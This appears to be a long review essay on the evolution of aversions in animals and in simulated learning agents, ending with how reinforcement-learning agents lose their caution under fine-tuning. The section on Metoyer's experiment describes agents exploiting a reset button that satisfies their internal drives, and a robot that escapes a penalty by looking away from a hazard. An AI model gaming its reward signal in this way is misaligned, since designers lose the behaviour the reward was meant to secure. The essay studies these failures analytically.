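A learner can do better by retreating needlessly more often and missing fewer real dangers. Suppose a cautious learner retreats from 30% of harmless cues but misses only 0.5% of real dangers. It does better than the absolute aversion even when the harm from a missed danger is set at 1,000.

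| Cost of a missed danger | Never retreat | Always retreat | Override, 5% errors of both kinds | Cautious override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 5.045 | 0.77 |

An animal that misses a danger can lose at most the offspring it would still have had, even if it dies. The loss from a retreat can rise steeply when the animal is in need. With $L$ at 1,000, the learner with 5% errors does better than the absolute aversion once the loss from a needless retreat exceeds about 5.8, and a starving animal that abandons a meal may well lose that much. This could be why hunger suppresses lasting pain in mice. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, which models when animals flee and call, also starts with fixed losses and later lets falling energy reserves change the decision.

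Breathing is at the other extreme. Taking a breath usually has almost no downside and going without air is soon fatal, so evolution favours a nearly absolute urge to breathe, which people feel when they try to hold their breath.

### The smoke detector principle

A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is annoying, but a less sensitive one might miss a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the body's defences, including pain, vomiting, coughing and anxiety. Each usually does little harm compared with the harm it can prevent, so a well-adjusted defence will produce many false alarms.

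Nesse's rule is to respond whenever the probability of danger exceeds the loss from responding divided by the loss from being caught unprepared. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee from any noise with more than a 1% chance of coming from a lion. This rule is equivalent to the comparison between always and never retreating, which favours retreat when $p$ exceeds $G/(L+G)$. Nesse's denominator equals $L+G$ because $L$ is the harm from being caught minus what the animal saved by not retreating.

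Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, and that this is normal. Strictly, that figure applies to noises right at the threshold for fleeing. An animal also flees from noises that are much more likely to be lions, so its overall share of false alarms will be lower.

The more easily a response is triggered, the more useful it is to be able to override it. If an animal hears 100 noises that each have a 1% chance of being a lion, fleeing from all of them uses 10,000 calories and prevents, on average, one attack equivalent to losing 10,000 calories. The animal gains nothing overall. If it could learn to tell the noises apart with a 5% error rate, its total loss would fall to about 1,090 calories. The easily triggered response protects the animal before it knows anything about its surroundings, and learning then removes most of the loss. VIB's *Meet the Superior Colliculus*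 makes the general point that an animal that always fled at the slightest hint of danger would probably not survive long.

The principle also suggests how an override is likely to fail. Nesse uses it to explain why doctors can often block a cough or a fever safely, since the defence is usually stronger than the situation requires. Occasionally, though, blocking it is disastrous, as when a patient whose cough is suppressed too much after surgery develops pneumonia. An animal that has learned to ignore a cue takes a similar risk, because ignoring it may be safe for months before the one time it isn't.

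### When learning beats a fixed response

The earlier comparison assumes a fixed error rate for the learner, but that rate depends on the environment. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens separated two kinds of change that earlier arguments had often treated as one. Change between generations makes an inherited response unreliable, while change within a lifetime makes experience unreliable, because what an animal learned yesterday may be wrong today. Evolution should favor learning when an animal's world differs from its parents' but then stays fairly regular during its life.

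A simple case with two possible actions shows why. Suppose the inherited action is right in a share $f$ of generations, and an animal's own experience points to the right action with probability $r$. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the animal should follow its experience when $r$ exceeds $f$ and otherwise ignore it. With $f=0.9$ and $r=0.8$, following experience raises the animal's error rate from 10% to 20%. With $f=0.5$ and the same $r$, it lowers the error rate from 50% to 20%.

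Aimee Dunlap tested this idea by evolving fruit flies under controlled conditions for 30 generations (Dunlap-Lehtilä 2009, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*). She varied how constant the best action was and how reliable experience was. The combination of the two determined whether learning or a fixed response evolved, as the theory predicts.

In a second experiment, published with Stephens in 2014, Dunlap varied how reliably smells and colours predicted an unpleasant taste. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue, smell or colour, had been reliable for their population. Dunlap told her university's news service (UMSL, 2014) that earlier explanations of such differences had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", or reasoning backwards from a known result.

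Prepared learning is biologists' term for an inherited readiness to learn some associations more easily than others. The standard example is that rats readily connect an upset stomach with something they tasted, but not with a light or a sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* explains that this is useful because, in nature, tastes are much more likely than lights or sounds to be related to illness. Prepared learning is a compromise between instinct and free learning. The animal makes fewer errors about the associations that mattered to its ancestors, and it learns the details from experience.

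Dunlap's second experiment tested what flies learned to associate with an unpleasant taste, not whether they could learn to tolerate the taste itself. It therefore shows that selection can change what an animal learns about a hazard, but not that selection can make an inborn aversion easier or harder to override. In *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) warn against treating behaviour as either learned or innate, because the learned and innate parts of a response may affect each other's evolution.

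### Tame animals on islands

Islands without predators are a natural experiment on the disadvantages of fear. In the Galápagos in 1835, Charles Darwin pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. William Cooper, Alexander Pyron and Theodore Garland confirmed the general pattern in 2014 by comparing how close a person could get to lizards of 66 species before they ran. Island lizards let a person get closer than mainland ones did, and closer still on islands farther from the mainland.

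When $p$ is close to zero, an animal that always retreats almost always loses $G$ for no benefit. Tameness on islands is therefore good evidence that needless flight is a real disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that tameness is inherited, because each lizard could have learned for itself that large approaching animals are harmless. Raising island and mainland lizards in the same conditions would distinguish inheritance from learning.

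In 2007 Thomas Rödl and colleagues reported that marine iguanas on the Galápagos that had never been hunted barely reacted to a person chasing them. After the researchers had caught them once, the iguanas fled sooner and showed a hormonal stress response, but they still let people get so close that they could not have escaped a cat or dog at that distance. Learning could strengthen the aversion only within a narrow range, so evolution had probably weakened the inherited part.

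Island tameness, where it is inherited, suggests that overriding a fear through learning is an inefficient way to deal with a danger that has gone for good, probably because every generation loses some fitness in learning the same lesson. If each young animal could quickly learn that it was safe, with no such loss, selection would have done little to weaken the inherited fear.

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, give a general reason for caution about such comparisons, which require assumptions about an evolutionary past that researchers often can't know. It is fairly safe to assume that a remote island had no predators, but islands also differ from the mainland in food and crowding, which affect how much an animal loses by running away.

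### Is relapse useful?

Most dangers don't vanish for good. A predator may leave and come back, or hunt in one valley but not the next. An animal that erased its fear after a few safe days would be at risk while relearning it.

Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why extinguished responses return. In the wild, conditions change, and a response that fails at one time and place may work at another. They argue that there has been no selection there for giving up a behaviour completely. Psychologists often treat these relapses as paradoxes because a rat in a bare laboratory box gains nothing by responding again.

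Their main examples come from foraging. Bumblebees and hummingbirds stop visiting a flower they have emptied, then return once it has had time to refill, which resembles spontaneous recovery. In both the laboratory and the wild, the tendency to return increases with the time since the last attempt and decreases after repeated failures. An animal that has stopped searching for food starts again when it finds a single item, since one seed may mean more nearby. This resembles reinstatement by a single shock.

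Anselme and Güntürkün acknowledge this emphasis on foraging but think the same evolutionary pressures apply to fear, because the two kinds of relapse look so similar. But relapse into searching gives an animal new information, as when a bee tries an old flower again and finds out whether it has refilled. Relapse into fear tends to prevent this, because a rat that becomes afraid again retreats without finding anything out.

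Their few examples of fear don't close this gap. Trinidad guppies dive when a model bird passes over the water and return to the surface after it has gone, but they are responding to a present danger, and no fear has been extinguished. Ducklings raised in a group react weakly to alarm calls, and they freeze much more after hearing distress calls. That looks more like reinstatement, although company, not extinction, weakened the first reaction.

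The smoke detector principle gives a better reason for fear to return. Suppose a predator has left and has a 0.2% chance of coming back on any given day. If a missed danger is as harmful as 100 needless retreats, retreating is worthwhile once the chance of danger passes about 1%. An animal that found the place safe yesterday should stay calm. After five days away, the chance that the predator is back has just passed the threshold, so the fear should return. If a missed danger is as harmful as 1,000 needless retreats, the fear should return after a single day. The principle thus predicts spontaneous recovery from the relative harms alone, and also predicts that fears of worse dangers should recover sooner.

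Fear of an expanding shadow doesn't fit this prediction well. If relapse protects animals from dangers that return, this fear should relapse easily, because a hawk can always come back and missing it can be fatal. Yet mice that had learned to ignore the disc were still calm two or three weeks later. They may have learned that the laboratory arena was safe, or two weeks may be too short for the fear to return.

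Relapse could also be a by-product of how brains store memories. Anselme and Güntürkün describe an artificial neural network that learned a task in one setting and underwent extinction in another. It started responding again when it returned to the first setting, although nobody had programmed it to. This renewal appeared only if the network replayed its past experiences during training, as the hippocampus seems to do. Anselme and Güntürkün cite the result as a clue to how renewal works, but it also shows that renewal can appear in a learner that was never selected for it.

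To show that relapse is an adaptation, researchers would need to find that it varies with a species' way of life. Anselme and Güntürkün predict that the old response will recover strongly in animals that feed on nectar, which refills, and more weakly in desert animals that live on unpredictable windblown seeds. They accept that their theory would fail if ecology did not shape relapse, or if giving animals other things to do did not reduce it. An equivalent test for fear would compare species whose predators come and go with related species whose predators are always there.

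The question also matters for exposure therapy, which confronts patients with what they fear until the fear subsides. Citing earlier reviews, Anselme and Güntürkün report that roughly 19–62% of patients benefit at first but later relapse, a range too wide to show how common relapse is in any particular clinic. They attribute many of these relapses to differences between the place of treatment and the places where patients later meet what they fear. If they are right, relapse doesn't mean that the therapy failed or that something is wrong with the patient's memory.

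### What genes cannot point to

All of these explanations assume that evolution could have built firmer aversions if they had improved fitness, but some aversions may be open to override because genes cannot specify what an animal should never do.

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) makes this argument by comparison with AI. Suppose a developer wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably have an internal concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows where in the network the concept will be or what form it will take. The developer therefore can't write code in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it.

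Turner argues that genes face the same problem with a brain, because the cortex probably learns from scratch, as in Byrnes's theory. A person's concept of death will form somewhere in the cortex, but which cells will hold it isn't fixed in advance, so genes can't wire up a circuit that detects thoughts of death and produces fear. For the same reason, they can't directly detect that someone is thinking about cheating on a partner or falling for a scam.

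One possible answer is that concepts settle in roughly the same place in everyone, so a circuit could look for them there. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in their brains, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. After revisions, Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several such concepts at about 3%.

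In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes similarly lists "Don't die" among the goals that a brain's built-in reward signal can't feasibly express. Evolution has to use substitutes that the body can sense, such as pain, bitterness and the feeling of suffocation. Each covers only some ways of dying. Clean-looking water that carries a deadly disease triggers no aversion, and it may still look inviting to a thirsty person who has been warned about it.

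On this view, the ability to go on a hunger strike is a side effect of the brain's flexibility, not a safeguard that evolution provided. Genes could install hunger but not a ban on starving for a political cause, because the brain has to learn about politics. Any brain flexible enough to pursue learned goals will sometimes pursue one that conflicts with an aversion.

The separation between old circuits and learned knowledge can also make an aversion harder to override. Byrnes describes knowing that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe and turning back anyway, because the brainstem responds to the drop, not the knowledge. The access problem therefore predicts firm aversions to things the senses can detect directly, and few or no inborn aversions to things that only a learned concept can identify.

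Byrnes also gives a reason why an aversion shouldn't control the whole brain even if it could. Imagine a camper, Ned, whose brain changes every connection that contributed to a bad experience. He hears scuttling in the night, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, as he should be, but he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. To stay accurate, perception has to be independent of what the animal would like to avoid. An animal that sees its situation accurately can discover that a feared thing is harmless.

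### Inborn responses to particular things

Animals have inborn responses to some quite specific things. For example, mice flee from an expanding disc, and rats freeze at the smell of a fox. These responses are not counterexamples to Turner's access argument, because genes can attach a detector to cells in the eye or the nose. They show that evolution can build an aversion to a shape or a smell, but not that it can build one to an idea.

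Genes can also influence behaviour through prepared learning, a tendency to learn some associations more easily than others. In experiments around 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys videos of other monkeys reacting with fear, from which the viewers learned to fear toy snakes. When the researchers edited the videos so that the same reactions seemed to be directed at artificial flowers, the viewers didn't learn to fear flowers. Genes can apparently favour one learned fear over another without encoding a complete concept of a snake, perhaps through a crude detector for long, winding shapes.

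A critical comment on Turner's essay argues that evolution built circuits for controlling the body long before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the signals those circuits produce. The concept of an armed stranger, for example, would then become linked to fear automatically as it formed, so genes wouldn't need to encode its location in the brain. Turner agrees that some of this probably happens but sees no good evidence that it gives genes reliable access to abstract concepts.

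Even if the comment is right, such a link would be learned, so further learning could change it. An aversion attached to a concept by association can be extinguished in a way that a detector wired to the retina can't. The comment therefore weakens the claim that genes can't influence how people feel about abstract dangers, but it supports the claim that genes can't make those feelings permanent.

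### Telling a benefit from a limit

The access argument explains why animals have no firm aversion to many dangers. It doesn't explain why they can override an aversion that genes can specify, such as a mouse's flight from an expanding shape. If firmness were always better, evolution could have just wired the detector to the escape circuit. But mice also have the vLGN, which can suppress escape, and learning can strengthen this suppression. This favours the view that being able to override some aversions is a benefit and not just a limitation, although the vLGN might have evolved for another purpose, such as preventing false alarms caused by the mouse's own movements.

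Better evidence would come from hazards for which the two explanations predict different results. If the firmness of an aversion depends on the harm it prevents, then among hazards that are equally easy to sense, the firmest aversions should be to those where ignoring the danger is most harmful compared with retreating needlessly. If firmness depends on access, the firmest aversions should be to the hazards that the senses detect most directly, however harmful they are. Holding one's breath fits both explanations, because the body detects the lack of fresh air directly and ignoring it does enormous harm.

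An evolution experiment could test the disadvantages more directly. Fruit flies have an inborn aversion to geosmin, an earthy-smelling chemical made by microbes that can poison them. They detect it with a single dedicated type of receptor, so access to the signal is not a problem. Researchers could raise some populations where geosmin always marks poisoned food, and others where food that smells of geosmin is usually safe and a second cue marks the poisoned food. After several dozen generations, they would measure how quickly flies from each population learn to ignore the smell.

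If losses in fitness matter, flies from the second group should learn faster. The researchers would also have to measure how strongly untrained flies avoid geosmin, because selection might simply have weakened the aversion, as it seems to have done on islands. If the populations differed only in that initial strength, that would suggest selection can adjust an aversion more easily than the override. Simulated evolution allows many more generations and complete control over the losses in fitness, but its results depend on which parts of the agent the programmer lets evolve.

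## What happens when aversions are evolved in simulation?

When researchers use a computer search to set an agent's built-in rewards, the search often produces aversions that nobody programmed. Simulated prey, for example, have evolved a fear of predators. But in other runs of the same simulation, the prey evolved to like the sight of predators. Agents in a world of harmful pits also evolved to like the sight of the pits. The search keeps the rewards that worked for one kind of learner in one kind of world, and these may not include the aversion a designer would expect.

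### An aversion to thirst

These simulations are versions of the optimal reward problem, in which the outer loop searches for the reward function whose learner scores best over whole lifetimes and many environments. Early mistakes count towards that score as much as later successes, so a reward that speeds up learning can beat one that copies the designer's measure of success.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a case in which the best reward includes an aversion. The agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed between environments. It scored a point for each step it wasn't hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking scored nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance on each step of becoming thirsty again.

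The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a fixed reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. The agents then used Q-learning for 75,000 steps. This reward function did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the first row had most of the influence. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, although it has no direct effect on the score. Some reward functions with a thirst penalty beat every one without, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Agents with some other reward functions were thirsty much less of the time but scored lower because they ate too rarely.

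An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn to drink, since Q-learning passes the value of a meal back to the steps that lead to it. The penalty for thirst helps by making thirst bad before the agent has learned how drinking is connected to eating. Agents given a fixed positive reward for eating and zero for everything else did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because they received no negative rewards. When most rewards are slightly negative, starting estimates near zero are optimistic, so the agent explores more.

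### Rewards that make up for a limited learner

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a reward different from the designer's goal helps because the learner is limited. If so, the best reward should change when the learner does. They tested this with a simulated bird that hunts worms in three dead-end corridors and whose designer wants it to eat as many as possible. They varied how many moves ahead the bird could plan and, at each depth, compared a reward only for eating with the best reward that could also include a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently.

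A bird that planned zero moves ahead acted at random regardless of its reward. A bird that planned at least eight moves ahead could find a route to any worm, and for this bird no reward beat one given only for eating. The bonus helped a lot at planning depths between these extremes. At some of these depths, a bird with the bonus did as well as a bird without it that planned two moves further ahead.

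The bonus for fresh actions is equivalent to an aversion (a penalty for repeating recent actions), because adding the same constant to all of this bird's rewards doesn't change its choices.

That aversion is even more useful when the bird can't see a worm until it reaches it. In a version by Singh and colleagues, a bird rewarded only for eating caught about one worm in 10,000 steps, compared with 61 for a bird that moved at random and 409 for a bird with the best reward. The first bird got stuck because its model of the world kept predicting worms where it had found them before. Shaping rewards could not have fixed this, because they leave the best policy unchanged, and according to the bird's faulty model, the best policy was to stay where it was.

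Another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments produced a more recognisable aversion. A dark room in the middle of the bird's world covered two squares, and the bird's location sensor gave the same reading in both. With a reward only for eating, the bird kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward included a large penalty for situations in which the bird's predictions kept failing. With that penalty, the bird took the long way round the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, close to the maximum for a bird that avoids the room.

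A new bird predicts badly everywhere, so this penalty alone might have made it avoid everything. The search therefore also gave it a small bonus, which faded with experience, for actions it had rarely tried.

The dark room is harmless, so avoiding it makes sense only for a bird that loses track of where it is. If a designer later gave the bird a better memory, so that it could walk straight through, its predictions would become accurate and the penalty for failed predictions would disappear by itself. A plain penalty for darkness should have helped the original bird about as much, so selection on that bird would have favored the two penalties about equally. But the darkness penalty would keep the improved bird on the long route forever.

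The penalty for failed predictions also worked in a different world, which had a giant fan instead of a dark room. The fan blew the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model couldn't represent the connection between the wind and the worm's position. The bird ate 0.078 worms per step with the reward from the dark-room search, 0.081 with the best reward for the windy world, and 0.034 with a reward only for eating. So a selected aversion can work outside the world that produced it, at least when the same learner meets another problem of the same kind. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration.

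### How lifespan changes the best penalty

An agent's lifespan also limits what it can learn. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple reward based on fitness would be enough if an agent lived long enough in a stable world and its learning method was guaranteed to find the best policy. Real lives are shorter, so how fast an agent learns usually matters more than the policy it would eventually reach.

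The shortcut problem shows how much lifespan can matter. Suppose crossing gives the agent a reward of 10 but does damage that the agent can't sense, so the designer values a crossing at only 2. The long way is worth 6 to both, so each crossing loses the designer 4 points. The designer therefore adds a penalty to the primary reward. With a penalty of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that starts with an estimate of 10 for crossing has to cross 16 times, as before, to learn to prefer the long way. With a penalty of 50, it has to cross only once.

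| Lifespan | Designer's score, penalty of 5 | Designer's score, penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trips | 56 | 116 |
| 10,000 trips | 59,936 | 59,996 |

Selection on short lives would strongly favour the larger penalty, which more than doubles the score. On long lives the two scores differ by only 0.1%, so chance could easily decide which penalty survives. Both agents would spend nearly all of a long life avoiding the hazard, and an observer could not tell that one aversion was ten times as strong as the other.

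### An inherited critic and a learned policy

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman published a simulation in which evolution could store an aversion in two places. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes agents that moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two neural networks. An evaluation network scored how good the agent's current situation was, and its inherited weights stayed fixed for life. An action network chose the agent's moves. It also started with inherited weights, but learning changed them.

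After each move, the agent compared the score of its new situation with that of the previous one. Learning made the move more likely in similar situations if the score had risen and less likely if it had fallen. The programmers set no target for evolution. Agents that gathered enough energy reproduced, while starvation and predators killed others.

An agent could therefore inherit an aversion to predators as a low score for being near one, as a tendency to move away, or as both. If it inherited only the low score, it would have to learn to escape. An agent with only the tendency could escape from the start, but if learning weakened that tendency, nothing would teach the agent to escape again.

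Over a long simulation run, Ackley and Littman tracked the genes that affected how agents approached food. In early generations, the genes for scoring food stayed fairly constant across the population, while the genes for the starting action weights varied. Later the pattern reversed. They explain this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals first have to learn gradually becomes inborn. At first, agents needed the inherited judgement that food is good to learn to approach it. Once they approached food from birth, the judgement mattered less, and mutations to it did less harm.

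Ackley and Littman used the term shielding for cases where good inborn behaviour keeps selection from removing a bad inherited evaluation. Suppose agents are born with a strong tendency to flee predators, and a mutation then makes the evaluation network score a nearby predator as good. The mutant still flees, so it survives and passes the mutation on.

But the mutant also keeps learning. Each time it flees, its score falls, and it becomes a little less likely to flee again. This hardly matters if it meets few predators in its life, but if its descendants live longer or meet predators more often, their own learning could erase the inborn avoidance. Selection would have favored an aversion that lasts only if the agents don't learn for too long.

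The original results warrant caution. Mitchell and Forrest note that nobody had fully analysed the change in the food genes or measured its strength. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, add that the original paper reported no statistical tests and left out many of the settings needed to repeat the experiment. They rebuilt the simulation and ran each design 4,000 times, measuring how long each population survived.

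Populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average. Those that only learned lasted 1,015 steps, and those that only evolved lasted 837, slightly less than agents that wandered at random (864). Ackley and Littman had found the same order, so the new simulation confirms the benefit of combining learning with evolution. But it stopped every run at 2,000 steps, when 12% of the populations that did both were still alive, so it doesn't test what happens to inherited evaluations over a long run.

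### Fear of predators, and a liking for pits

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, used a design without inborn behaviour. Their prey and predators inherited only the weights in a reward function, which for prey was

$$r=w_{\text{eat}}\,n+0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,m+0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}}+0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

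Here $n$ is the amount of food eaten on that step and $m$ is how hard the animal is moving. The two $s$ terms measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for out of sight to 1 for touching. A negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ is a fear of predators. At a weight of −20, for example, seeing a predator at a closeness of 0.5 takes away one point per step.

Each newborn inherited its parent's weights with random changes. It then had to learn how to behave, starting with a random neural network. The first generation's weights were close to zero, so the prey had almost no fear at the start. Animals died when they ran out of energy, and predators gained energy by catching prey.

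Five runs each covered nearly 500 generations of prey. In three, most prey evolved a fear of predators. In the other two, most evolved to like the sight of predators. The prey in those two runs also developed a strong liking for each other, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had replaced individual escape as a defence.

One of the three fearful runs provides some support for this. About halfway through, the prey split into two family lines. One mostly liked predators and lived in larger groups, while the other feared them, turned away from them more sharply and spent more time alone. The two lines coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful one became more numerous. Since both lasted that long, selection for survival didn't determine whether the prey would be afraid.

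When the researchers made hunting easier by giving predators larger mouths, the prey evolved a stronger fear and a stronger attraction to each other. When they increased the food supply, fewer prey were afraid. This result is less reliable than the others because one species often died out when food was plentiful, and the researchers had to run the simulation 13 times to get five usable runs. Less food made little difference to fear, perhaps because it also reduced the average number of predators from about 23 to 18.

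They then replaced the predators with stationary pits. Falling into a pit took away 10 units of energy, as much as ten items of food provide. The agents still evolved a positive weight for the sight of pits in all five runs they survived.

Kanagawa and Doya suggest several reasons. Food tended to accumulate around the pits, so agents that approached them found more to eat. Falls were dangerous but often not fatal, and some agents survived three or four. The number of pits also stayed constant, whereas predators multiplied when prey were plentiful. They conclude that active hunting may be important for the evolution of fear. But the pits differed from the predators in all of these ways, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. Deadly pits with no food around them might well have produced fear.

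The reward function may also have contributed. It has a term for seeing a pit but none for falling into one, so an agent that falls in loses 10 units of energy but receives no punishment to learn from. Evolution could make agents like or dislike the whole area around a pit, but it couldn't make them like the area and dislike the fall. If the simulation had also let a penalty for injury evolve, like pain in animals, the agents might have learned to gather food at the edge.

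### A button that satisfies every need

In all of these simulations, the agents could take the same actions that were available while selection shaped their rewards. Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when a learner gets an extra action in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*.

The agents had to solve small puzzles with keys and doors. Besides the reward for solving a puzzle, they received an internal reward based on four needs, which seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box could each relieve. Every need $h_k$ starts an episode at 0.5, and some grow with time. Together they form a total drive

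$$V=\sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

and on each step the agent earns the amount by which $V$ falls. A search chose the weights, how much each event relieved its need, and how fast the needs grew. It tested 120 candidates on two puzzles, using the scores of earlier candidates to choose later ones.

The winning weights were 0.554 for new views, 0.632 for picking up, 0.966 for dropping and 0.406 for doors and boxes. The first pickup in an episode reduced the need for pickups to zero and gave a reward of $0.632\times0.5^2$, or about 0.16 points. That need never grew back, so later pickups gave no reward. The same was true of dropping things and of doors and boxes. The reward therefore encouraged an agent to do each useful kind of action once, but not to repeat it for more points.

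Metoyer measured performance by an agent's average success rate over the whole of training, from 0 to 1. On a harder puzzle that the search had never included, agents with the winning reward averaged 0.457, while agents rewarded only for solving the puzzle averaged 0.004. Agents with a hand-designed reward averaged 0.768, but that reward included terms for the particular key and door that mattered in that puzzle. The drives found by the search were therefore useful beyond the puzzles used to find them, though this was only one new puzzle.

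The next test reused one of the original puzzles and added a free action that set all four needs to zero. The twenty agents that learned with this reset action had a mean performance of 0.136, and four of them mastered the puzzle. The twenty that learned without it averaged 0.829, and all of them mastered the puzzle. Agents with no internal reward had averaged 0.286 in a separate set of runs, so the reward found by search was probably worse than none once the reset action was available.

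The arithmetic explains why a reset is so attractive. At the start of an episode, the total drive is

$$V=0.5^2\,(0.554+0.632+0.966+0.406)\approx0.64$$

This is also the most internal reward that an agent can earn in a whole episode with these weights. An agent that resets on the first step receives all of it at once. Picking up the key and opening the door then earn no internal reward, so the agent loses the guidance that had made the puzzle learnable. The agents with the reset action earned slightly more internal reward per episode than the others (0.637 compared with 0.592) but usually failed the puzzle.

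Near the end of training, the agents with the button pressed it on about 8% of steps, less than the 14% expected from random choice among seven actions. Their other behaviour also stayed much closer to random than that of the agents without the button. The loss of guidance explains this fairly well, but not why they did worse than agents that never had an internal reward.

### Dangers and options outside the search

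Metoyer studied drives that attract an agent to events, not aversions that keep it away from hazards. The result is still relevant to aversions because a penalty in the primary reward also depends on an internal signal. The robot that turns its camera away from broken glass escapes its penalty much as these agents reset their needs. If all the robots in a search had fixed cameras, a penalty for seeing glass would keep them as safe as a penalty for touching it, so the search could not favor one over the other. The two penalties would have different effects only once a robot had a camera that could turn.

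The agents in the reset experiment learned from scratch with the button available, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that had already learned to solve the puzzle would abandon its habits when the button appeared. Such an agent might never try the button, or might try it once and gradually change. Adding the button after an agent has learned the puzzle would test more directly whether an installed aversion survives learning.

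A new option can overcome an aversion without interfering with the reward signal. In the shortcut problem, agents with penalties of 5 and 50 had almost identical records under selection on long lives. If the prize for crossing later rises by 10 points, crossing is worth 15 to the agent with the smaller penalty. Once it has learned about the prize, it will cross on every trip, while the agent with the larger penalty will keep taking the long way.

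Selected aversions can also help in new conditions. The bird's penalty for failed predictions also helped it cope with the fan, and the searched drives helped on an unseen puzzle. But a good score in the search is evidence only about the learner, lifespan and options that the search included, and it can exaggerate how well a reward works even under those conditions. The winning drives scored 0.692 in the search but 0.596 when Metoyer retested them on the same puzzles with new random seeds, possibly because luck had raised the first score.

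Metoyer recommends widening the search to include exploits that designers anticipate, such as a reset action, and puzzles that differ more in structure. In the shortcut problem, a designer could occasionally raise the prize during the search, which would eliminate the agents with a penalty of 5. The designer would still have to decide how large a prize to try, and an agent selected to resist a prize of 20 might give in to one of 100.

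## Do neural agents forget their caution when trained on a new task?

Neural agents often lose their caution when they train on something new, and this can happen without their going near the hazard. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained simulated agents to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice, then trained them on a lake with the holes in different places. Back on the original lake, the agents avoided the holes on only 10% of attempts.

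### How learning in one place changes behaviour in another

A neural network calculates every estimate from the same weights, instead of storing a separate entry for each action as the table in the shortcut problem does. A change that corrects one estimate therefore also moves others.

Suppose a tiny network has one weight for "outdoors" and one for "steep", and adds up whichever apply. Both weights are -10, so the hazard, which is outdoors and steep, has an estimate of -20. The long way is an indoor passage with its own weight of 6. The agent now starts a new task in a flat meadow, where each visit brings a reward of 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit moves the outdoors weight a tenth of the way towards 20. After $n$ visits, the estimate for the hazard is

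$$\big(20-30(0.9)^n\big)-10=10-30(0.9)^n$$

The same formula applies to a tabular agent that crosses the hazard $n$ times unharmed. After twenty visits to the meadow, the agent prefers to cross a hazard it has not seen since its training began. Interference can also strengthen the agent's fear of the hazard, as it would after a bad experience in the meadow. Either error lasts only while the agent collects no data at the hazard itself.

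### Skills that fade before the agent needs them

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed how much damage forgetting can do. They divide a task into near states, which the agent visits from the beginning, and far states, which it reaches only after mastering the near ones. In a state coverage gap, a pretrained agent is good in the far states but bad in the near ones, and it forgets how to act in the far states while it learns the near ones. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent has imitated an expert and is fairly good everywhere, but its small errors add up, so it seldom reaches the far states. Fine-tuning then improves its behaviour in the near states while its behaviour in the far states deteriorates.

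The researchers demonstrated a coverage gap in the video game Montezuma's Revenge by pretraining an agent on the rooms from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuning it on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 fell while it was learning the earlier rooms. It reached Room 7 again after about 20 million steps and began to improve there, but never returned to its original success rate.

The test of imperfect cloning used the dungeon game NetHack. The pretrained agent had learned from 115 billion recorded steps of play by a rule-based program. It scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, but fine-tuning with methods that preserve old behaviour raised the score to over 10,000, a record for neural agents at the time.

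These experiments measured skills, but there are reasons to expect caution to survive less well. A cautious agent avoids the hazard, so it doesn't visit that part of the task while its caution works. An agent can practise a forgotten skill again when it reaches the part of the task that needs it, but it may have to relearn forgotten caution from an accident. Caution also seldom brings an immediate reward, and in NetHack the fine-tuned agents stopped solving a box-pushing puzzle whose reward comes only much later in the game.

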